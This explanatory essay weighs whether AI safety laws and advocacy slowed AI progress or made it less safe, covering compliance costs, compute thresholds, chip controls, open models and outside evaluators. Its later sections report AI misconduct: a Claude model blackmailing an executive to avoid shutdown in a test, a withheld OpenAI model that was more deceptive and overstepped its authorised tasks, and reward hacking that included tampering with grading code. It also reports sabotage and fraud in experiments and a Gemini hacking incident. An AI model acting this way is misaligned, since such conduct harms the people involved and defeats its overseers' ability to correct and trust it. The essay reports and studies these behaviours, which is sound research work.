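SB 53 mainly requires paperwork. According to Cooley, besides its framework, model reports and incident reports, a large developer must send the state summaries of its risk assessments of models used inside the company, normally every three months. If Anthropic hired 100 people for this work at $500,000 each, which is probably far more than it needs, it would spend $50 million a year. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The extra staff would cost as much in a year as Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in about 11 hours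 of that quarter.

Scott Alexander's estimate that safety rules add 1–2% to training costs is much higher, but it still implies a short delay. Anthropic's computing budget grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company with a 2% smaller budget would reach any given level of spending about five days later. A rule that cost ten times as much would delay it by less than two months, and the delay would not grow as long as the cost stayed at the same share of the budget.

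Waiting for outside tests could delay a release more than paperwork does. The European Code of Practice usually requires a developer to involve independent evaluators before it releases one of the most powerful models. If their tests took four weeks and all other work had to stop, every release would come about a month late, as in the example above. In practice, outside evaluators can work while the company runs its own tests and prepares the product. SB 53 doesn't require outside tests, and the leading developers were already publishing safety reports with their models before it took effect.

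Companies also spend money on safety work that no law requires. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research computing power in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If Anthropic had moved all of it to making models more capable, and if computing power were the only limit on research, the company would have been about 16 days further ahead. The true figure is probably smaller, since some safety research also improves products, as training on human feedback did. On these rough numbers, the researchers the movement sent into Anthropic may have slowed the company more than California's law did, but still only slightly.

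### Which models the thresholds reach

A law can't do much to slow models that it doesn't cover. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Many of these models used considerably fewer, and some advanced the frontier.

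The thresholds in the American laws would therefore miss most of one leading company's new models, even given how these laws count computing power. California counts the original training run as well as the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that Anthropic's figure also includes those later stages.

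| Law | Threshold | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | All the training that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning and the making of synthetic training data |
| SB 53, California | 10^26 | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 and $100 million of computing | Also covered models distilled from a frontier model |
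| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | 10^26 | As in California |

The differences can matter near the threshold. A developer might use 6 × 10^25 operations for the original run, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate training data with another model. The European method gives a total of 1.1 × 10^26. California's text doesn't mention generated data, so the developer could argue that its total is 9 × 10^25 and that its model is not a frontier model under state law.

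New York's legislators also removed the rule on distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can give the smaller model much of the larger one's ability with far less training. The original act would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model, but the amended act covers it only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

Anthropic probably isn't entirely exempt from the American laws. A developer with enough revenue has to publish a framework once it has trained, or started to train, one frontier model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought that Anthropic's largest models probably exceeded the threshold for frontier models and that some of its Opus models did not. If he is right, California's general duties apply to the company, but it does not legally have to publish a report with each model below the threshold.

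IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, thinks the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the rules because they relied on this threshold alone. That would be a more basic problem than SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident. He said that Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks it trains models more efficiently than they do.

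Opponents of regulation warned that a fixed threshold would catch more and more ordinary companies as computing became cheaper. So far, developers have also learned to build capable models with less computing, and some of the most capable models have fallen below the threshold. If improved methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, just above Europe's much lower threshold. The commenter backslashN pointed out that this is also a problem for international agreements, since many proposals rely on monitoring large computing centres.

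Kaplan's revelation weakens the claims that these laws slowed AI and that they made it safer. He was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed using pretraining loss to set limits. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text in the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Each company would promise not to go below an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who considers this better than counting computing power, because efficiency gains explain much of the recent speed-up. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches them to write code and solve scientific problems. The companies have not agreed on a limit.

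### Late launches in Europe

Europeans did wait longer for some AI products, but laws on privacy and competition explain the best-known delays.

| Product | Delay | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Unavailable for about four weeks in spring 2023 | Privacy |
| Google's Bard | Reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after its American launch | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on phones | Reached the EU in spring 2025, about five months after its American launch | Competition |
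| Meta AI | Reached the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch | Privacy |

Italy's privacy regulator objected to the way OpenAI collected personal data and checked users' ages. Ireland's regulator, which supervises many American technology companies for the EU, wanted more information about Bard. It also asked Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products.

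All four products reached European users before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The coming law may have made some companies more cautious, but they mostly cited other laws, which Europe would have had even without a safety movement. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and America on the same day, 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began. That launch shows that a company could release a leading model under the Act without making Europeans wait, though the Act may still cause delays in other cases.

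A late launch also has little effect on how fast AI develops. Google had already trained the model behind Bard when it kept the product out of Europe, and its researchers could start on the next one. The company lost some customers and feedback for a few months. European users lost more, because they couldn't use Bard during that time.

### The model OpenAI held back

The strongest recent example of a release delayed for safety comes from OpenAI, which had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. In *Managing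 frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

The delay lasted only between a few weeks and two months, because OpenAI released a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a two-month delay leaves OpenAI's customers with a horizon about 32% shorter during the wait. The effect on the whole frontier was smaller, since customers could use other companies' models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which was released in the same period. The decision also doesn't seem to have stopped OpenAI's research, because Pachocki's figures include an unreleased internal model from November.

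No regulator ordered OpenAI to hold the model back. California's fines for breaking a published framework are tiny compared with the revenue from a new flagship model. Earlier in September, the European Commission had warned that it could recall models. That was probably a bigger worry, though neither OpenAI nor the press reports named it as the reason.

The movement's influence is more plausible here than in the case of compliance costs. Safety researchers developed the idea of testing a model for deception, and many of the people who run such tests inside companies came from the movement or read its work. OpenAI also made the decision less than three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned, while it was under intense public pressure. But it had commercial reasons too. Businesses don't want an agent that lies to them or strays from its task, and another break-in so soon after the one at Hugging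 Face could have been ruinous. A company with no safety researchers might have noticed the fault later, perhaps after release, and then withdrawn the model anyway. The movement most likely led OpenAI to find the problem earlier and take it more seriously.

Promises to slow the whole frontier have had less visible effect. Cheng described the agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI in September as a rare moment. Two months later Anthropic released the model with the record score on Epoch AI's index, and its unreleased November model was better still. Amodei had written that progress would still seem fast, so a new record doesn't mean he broke a promise, but anyone who credits or blames his essay for a slowdown needs evidence other than these results.

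### Chips for China

The American government's strongest restrictions on AI development apply to Chinese companies. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it tightened the rules a year later. President Trump loosened some limits on Nvidia's chips in 2025. Since 19 November 2026 a new rule has also required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad because they could not import them.

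Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. US chip controls are only part of the cause, since American companies also have more money to spend and China has favoured its own chipmakers. But Chinese developers complain more about the controls than about money. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were his company's real problem. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. The report relies on unnamed sources and the delay is only a forecast, but it would be far longer than any delay that could plausibly be blamed on SB 53.

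Smuggling weakens the effect of export controls on Chinese AI development. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. That is less than a third of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter, so this smuggling can't have closed the gap in computing power by itself. Chinese engineers may also have learned to train models more efficiently because of chip shortages, which would offset some of the delay.

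The safety movement helped bring about the chip controls, but powerful supporters outside the movement also pushed for them. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, whose researchers studied how the United States could use its hold over the chip supply. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had worked on existential risk at Oxford and later advised the Biden White House on technology and national security. Anthropic has lobbied for strict controls, and Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, has lobbied against them.

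Yet most of the officials and legislators who supported the controls wanted to keep AI from strengthening China's armed forces. Before the Georgetown centre could have had much influence, the first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines. Without the movement, the US government would probably still have restricted chip exports to China, perhaps somewhat later and with less attention to the chips that matter most for training AI.

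The controls probably did not slow the frontier, because American companies lead it. They may even have helped those companies. Nvidia could not make enough of its best chips to meet demand, so the chips it could not sell in China were available to American buyers. That would please people who supported the controls in order to win a race with China, but it is a much smaller success for people who want AI progress to slow worldwide.

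## Whether AI became less safe

Critics who say that safety advocacy made AI less safe, such as Petti in Reason, rely on several claims that can be checked. Few companies can now afford to compete at the frontier, but the price of computing explains this far better than any safety law does. Neither the EU's AI Act nor any American frontier law forbids open-weight models. Outsiders know more about how the leading companies handle danger than they did in 2023, though the companies still control much of what reaches the public. Experiments support the claim that writing about dangerous AI can teach models to misbehave, but later training seems to remove most of the effect.

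### How many companies can compete

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* attributes the world's most powerful AI systems to a handful of companies and research laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates the computing power of the five developers with the most at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably at least 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google DeepMind probably used a little under half of Google's 4 to 5 million, and Meta's AI laboratory probably had less than OpenAI. Together, the five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

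By one measure the frontier has become more competitive. In the spring of 2023 GPT-4 had no close rival, whereas in November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released leading models within three weeks. But computing power is becoming more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and theirs was growing faster than everyone else's. Epoch AI gives a deliberately simple example in which the two start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples. After *n* years their share would be

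20% × (4/3)^*n*,

or about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five.

Safety laws can't have caused much of this. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, when frontier developers had few legal duties in America and Europe. President Biden's reporting rule lasted until January 2025, and the European duties began that August. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. A compliance team that cost $50 million a year would add 0.1% to that bill.

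The shortage of chips is a much bigger obstacle for a newcomer. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Memphis data centre and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. Both companies are among the five developers best supplied with chips, and a university has little chance of outbidding them.

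Konwinski thinks fear of misuse also encourages concentration, because it makes central control of AI seem reasonable. This fear may well affect whom companies allow to use their best models, but it explains much less about who can afford to build them.

### Whether exempting small companies is enough

The $500 million revenue thresholds in New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 largely address the complaint that compliance costs will crush start-ups. If the duties cost $5 million a year, a company just above the threshold would spend 1% of its revenue on them. If its revenue then grew tenfold in a year, as Anthropic's did in 2025, the share would fall to 0.1%.

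The exemption addresses only some versions of the charge. A large company can still influence the standards its future rivals will have to meet, and New York's new office can add reporting duties later. Critics who fear a licensing system worry mainly about who will control it, which a revenue threshold in today's disclosure laws can't determine.

A revenue threshold also leaves a safety gap, because a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A research company with wealthy investors could train a very capable model before it sold anything. Legislators accepted this gap to protect small companies, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to give the largest companies a monopoly.

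### What the laws do to open-weight models

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, came closest to restricting open-weight models. Its shutdown requirement caused particular alarm, although it covered only copies the developer still controlled. Meta would have needed a way to shut down a covered Llama model on its own servers, but not copies on other people's computers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the models open-source developers downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

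Other parts of the bill would have been harder for open-weight developers. Before training a model, a developer would have had to give reasonable assurance that neither the model nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that has released a model's weights can't correct a mistake later, as a company that sells access through its own servers can. Companies that ran large computing clusters would also have needed the ability to cut off a customer who was training a covered model, which would have affected open-weight developers who rent their computers.

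The frontier laws that California, New York and Illinois later enacted don't ban releasing weights, and the EU's AI Act even favours open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights and basic information about it under a free and open licence doesn't have to write the technical documents that other developers must prepare for the AI Office and for companies that build on their models. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

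That exception could matter more as open models grow. The AI Office can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Officials may therefore demand stronger evidence of safety before an open release, and a cautious company might keep its weights private. By late November 2026 the Office had not ordered any withdrawal.

So far the thresholds have spared most of the best open models. The table gives training estimates from Epoch AI.

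| Open-weight model | Developer | Estimated operations | Share of the EU threshold (10^25) | Share of California's (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, China | 5.8 × 10^24 | 58% | 5.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, United States | 4.9 × 10^24 | 49% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | Alibaba, China | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% | 4.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai, China | 4.4 × 10^24 | 44% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, China | 4.2 × 10^24 | 42% | 4.2% |

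SB 1047 would not have covered any of these models either, because its threshold was also 10^26 operations. Larger models may cross the European threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

### Why the best open models are Chinese

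If safety rules had deprived the public of open models, the gap between open and closed models should have grown after the rules began. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind the frontier on average. Its estimate for early 2026 was four months, too small a change to show a trend. The gap is wider in hacking, where Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts open models six to seven months behind. Defenders and attackers who rely on open models both have to wait that long for a given ability.

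Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model, performs close to the best closed models. In Moonshot's own tests, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, but the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

American companies still build the best models overall. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private because they earn money by selling access. Meta used to be the main exception, but in April 2026 it offered its Muse Spark model only through its own servers. Mark Zuckerberg had written in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released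 openly. This is some evidence for the critics, since a leading advocate of openness gave safety as a reason for limiting it. But Meta also had a commercial reason to keep its models private, because it was spending heavily to catch up with OpenAI.

Chinese developers probably have more reason to release open models. They have fewer chips for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. When a company releases a model's weights, other people can supply the computers, and foreign businesses that don't want to send data to China can run the model in their own countries. China's six leading AI companies also earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they give up less revenue by making a model free. If this is right, the American chip controls that the safety movement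 supported may have encouraged Chinese companies to release open models.

The strongest recent pressure to restrict open models in America also concerned China. Several states banned DeepSeek's app from government devices in 2025, mainly because they feared Chinese surveillance. According to Masnick's *ai safety* posts on Techdirt, the Trump administration considered limiting open-weight models in July 2026, and supporters used the same national security arguments they had used against TikTok. Nvidia organised the open letter against such limits, which by Scott's count had 25 signatories on 24 July and more than 270 by 3 August. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after commentators noticed that their names were missing, but Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign.

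### What outsiders can see

Companies have sometimes used safety as a reason for secrecy. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and computing power from its technical report, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason mattered. As late as December 2026, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said that public estimates of the computing power used to train Anthropic's models had usually been too high.

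On the other hand, no frontier developer had published a safety framework when GPT-4 appeared. California now requires the largest developers to publish one, and researchers can compare what a company promised with what it later did. Many people made that comparison when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

The public learns much less from incident reports. Companies send them to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. Officials may therefore know about a serious failure long before outside researchers can learn from it.

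The largest change came in the autumn of 2026, when companies began to admit outside evaluators. In September Amodei had called for evaluators with employee-like access, and Legum objected that it was unclear how this would work in practice. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) partly answered that objection by saying that six METR staff members would receive such access at Anthropic. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

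OpenAI followed in November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Some redaction is reasonable, because an evaluator could otherwise reveal a security weakness or a training method that a rival would copy. But even a narrow right to redact can cover the most important evidence, as it did in METR's October report on Anthropic's research. Readers had to trust the conclusions that METR's staff drew from the redacted evidence.

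### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The announcement came after Amodei called for outside evaluators and before OpenAI made its own agreements with them. The company said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". The researchers disputed that account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

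The disagreement is partly about the evaluator METR. As the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak recalled being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

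Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. An employer can have a good reason to dismiss someone for mishandling secrets, even if that person was trying to make a product safer. But whatever the reason, a dismissal could have a harmful effect on other staff. An embedded evaluator has to ask employees what went wrong, and people who fear for their jobs will answer guardedly.

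California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or through suitable channels inside the company. It might not protect employees who talk to METR, because METR is a private non-profit. Legislators could close the gap by also protecting what staff tell an evaluator that their company has given access.

The dismissals are evidence of secrecy at one frontier company, but poor evidence that safety advocates caused it. Those dismissed were safety researchers who wanted an outside evaluator to know more.

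### Whether warnings teach models to misbehave

Language models learn from internet text, which contains many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive or kill people. A model trained on them might behave the same way when told it is an AI. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* suggests role-play as one possible mechanism. If a prompt resembles the opening of a story about a scheming machine, the model may continue the story. In that case, safety advocates' writing about dangerous AI would contribute to the behaviour it warns about.

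Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's belief that one model's attempts at blackmail came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", and concludes that a positive view of the world has never been more valuable to society.

The blackmail happened in a test that Anthropic described in 2025. The company gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional business. Claude read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the AI system down at 5 p.m. It then threatened the executive. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside tests.

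In 2025 *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, tested the theory by training Anthropic models on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described Claude as often cheating, by scoring well on a task while defeating its purpose, and the other described Claude as never doing so. Neither set contained examples of cheating. In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of cheating from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. The first set did not increase cheating in the second-largest model, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Realistic later training removed nearly all of the increase in the most harmful behaviour, such as tampering with the code that graded the model's work.

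*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) trained language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary internet text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then had to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations.

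On the questions that matched the invented documents, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering reduced this to 31%, and adding stories about good AI reduced it to 9%. Adding stories about bad AI raised it to 51%, about the same as random guessing (50%). The stories about bad AI had no effect on a second set of questions, drawn from textbooks, where the models with and without them both chose the bad action 40% of the time.

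After later training, however, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. If so, hiding every warning from a model could make it harder to train.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested some of the same documents on a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini. Korbak and Balesni, two of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, were among its authors. The team gave one copy of the model 230,000 documents about good AI, gave another the same number about bad AI, and gave a third none. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. The copies still differed in the expected order on questions like those in the documents. In realistic conversations,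 the copies given good and bad documents did not differ consistently, and in tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies did not differ significantly on average. The experiment used only about 340 million tokens per copy, so more might have had a stronger effect.

Anthropic had more success with good examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behaved admirably, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

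| Study | Model | Change in training text | Effect on bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Anthropic's largest test model | Added text about a Claude that cheats | 4.7% to 9.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | Same | Added text about a Claude that doesn't cheat | 4.7% to 3.5% |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Removed most discussion of AI | 45% to 31% |
| Tice and colleagues | Same | Added text about bad AI | 45% to 51% |
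| Tice and colleagues | Same | Added text about good AI | 45% to 9% |
| OpenAI | Similar in size to o4-mini | Added text about good or bad AI | No significant difference in agent tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | A Claude model | Added constitution documents and positive stories | 65% to 19% |

The percentages come from different tests, so they show the direction of each effect but not which study found the largest one.

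### Who wrote the dangerous text

These experiments make it plausible that writing about AI affects how models behave, but they give much less reason to blame the safety movement. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude most likely learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, which has portrayed murderous machines for over a century. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, robots wipe out nearly all of humanity.

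They also think gaps in Anthropic's safety training largely caused the blackmail. That training had consisted mostly of conversations, so when Claude 4 had to act as an agent, it reverted to behaviour it had learned from internet text. This explanation, which Marginal Revolution's short post leaves out, means that a developer can correct the behaviour without asking anyone to stop writing.

Tice and colleagues' filter removed both safety research and villains such as HAL 9000, so the fall from 45% to 31% doesn't show which of them caused the harm. Their documents about bad AI are a closer test of safety writing, because the researchers based the situations in them on well-known safety texts. One situation came from *AI 2027*, the scenario that Petti attacked. Those documents produced the rise of six percentage points that did not extend to the textbook questions.

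The amount of text matters too. If the movement has published 1 billion tokens and a company trains a model on 20 trillion, the movement's writing would make up 0.005% of the total, or one two-hundredth of the share that Tice and colleagues added. That writing might still have more influence than its size suggests, because it is unusually detailed about how an AI system could deceive its developers.

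Developers have better remedies than asking people to stop publishing warnings, which would also keep those warnings from legislators and engineers. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones and lowered the model's scores on tests of ability by only a few points. In a later experiment, Young and other researchers trained a model with 120 billion parameters on documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a marked mode. This confined most of the bad behaviour to that mode.

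The result with Claude's constitution is also relevant to Petti's complaint about "bizarre design choices". Documents about the constitution helped make the model less likely to use blackmail to resist a shutdown, although the tests did not examine Mustafa Suleyman's fear that the constitution could make Claude harder to control.

### What testing and reporting caught

Safety testing has also found dangerous behaviour that companies then reduced. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic tested for such behaviour during training, and those tests helped reveal the blackmail. The company changed its methods, and Kutasov and colleagues report large improvements from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is another example.

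The tests continue to reveal new faults. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which frontier models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. The experiments don't show how often such things happen in ordinary use, but developers can learn from them what to look for. People who worry about loss of control have done much of this testing.

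A company that looks only at one test can also wrongly conclude that it has solved a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But the model still misbehaved far more often than later models did in situations very different from the test.

Testing can cause harm if the developer doesn't contain it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so safety work needs the same precautions as other work with powerful models. Skipping tests is also risky, because the same behaviour might then appear when customers use the model.

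*We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists more incidents that AI companies disclosed in September 2026. On 10 September Anthropic described how people had evaded its safeguards to attempt cyberattacks, mass surveillance and weapons development. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further breaches by its models. On 18 September Google announced that Gemini had hacked three companies' systems about four months earlier, in May.

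### Why incident counts can't settle the question

Millar reads this series of announcements as a failure of AI safety, but it could also mean that companies had begun to look harder for incidents and admit them. Both can be true, and a count of public incidents can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Suppose that 100 serious incidents happen in one year and companies report 10% of them. The next year, a law requires companies to report incidents. Safety improves and only 80 incidents happen, but companies report half of them. The public count rises from 10 to 40, although the true number has fallen by a fifth. An opponent of the law could say that incidents quadrupled after it took effect.

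It is just as easy to mistake a fall in reported incidents for an improvement in safety. The count can fall while the danger grows if companies define an incident narrowly or staff become afraid to speak up. SB 53's duty to report a loss of control, for example, is so narrow that a company could comply fully and still leave out most of the failures that researchers want to study.

Growing use also distorts incident counts. If people give AI agents four times as many tasks and incidents double, the risk per task has halved even though the public suffers twice as much harm. Both figures matter, but outsiders rarely know how many tasks the agents performed, so they usually can't calculate the risk per task.

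Surveys avoid part of the problem because they don't depend on what companies report. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026, after the launch of the powerful Claude Fable 5, and found no detectable increase. That counts against the fear that the model's release would soon cause a wave of attacks on ordinary people. But the polls covered only a few months, could have missed a small rise, and asked individuals, who may never learn that someone has hacked their hospital or bank.
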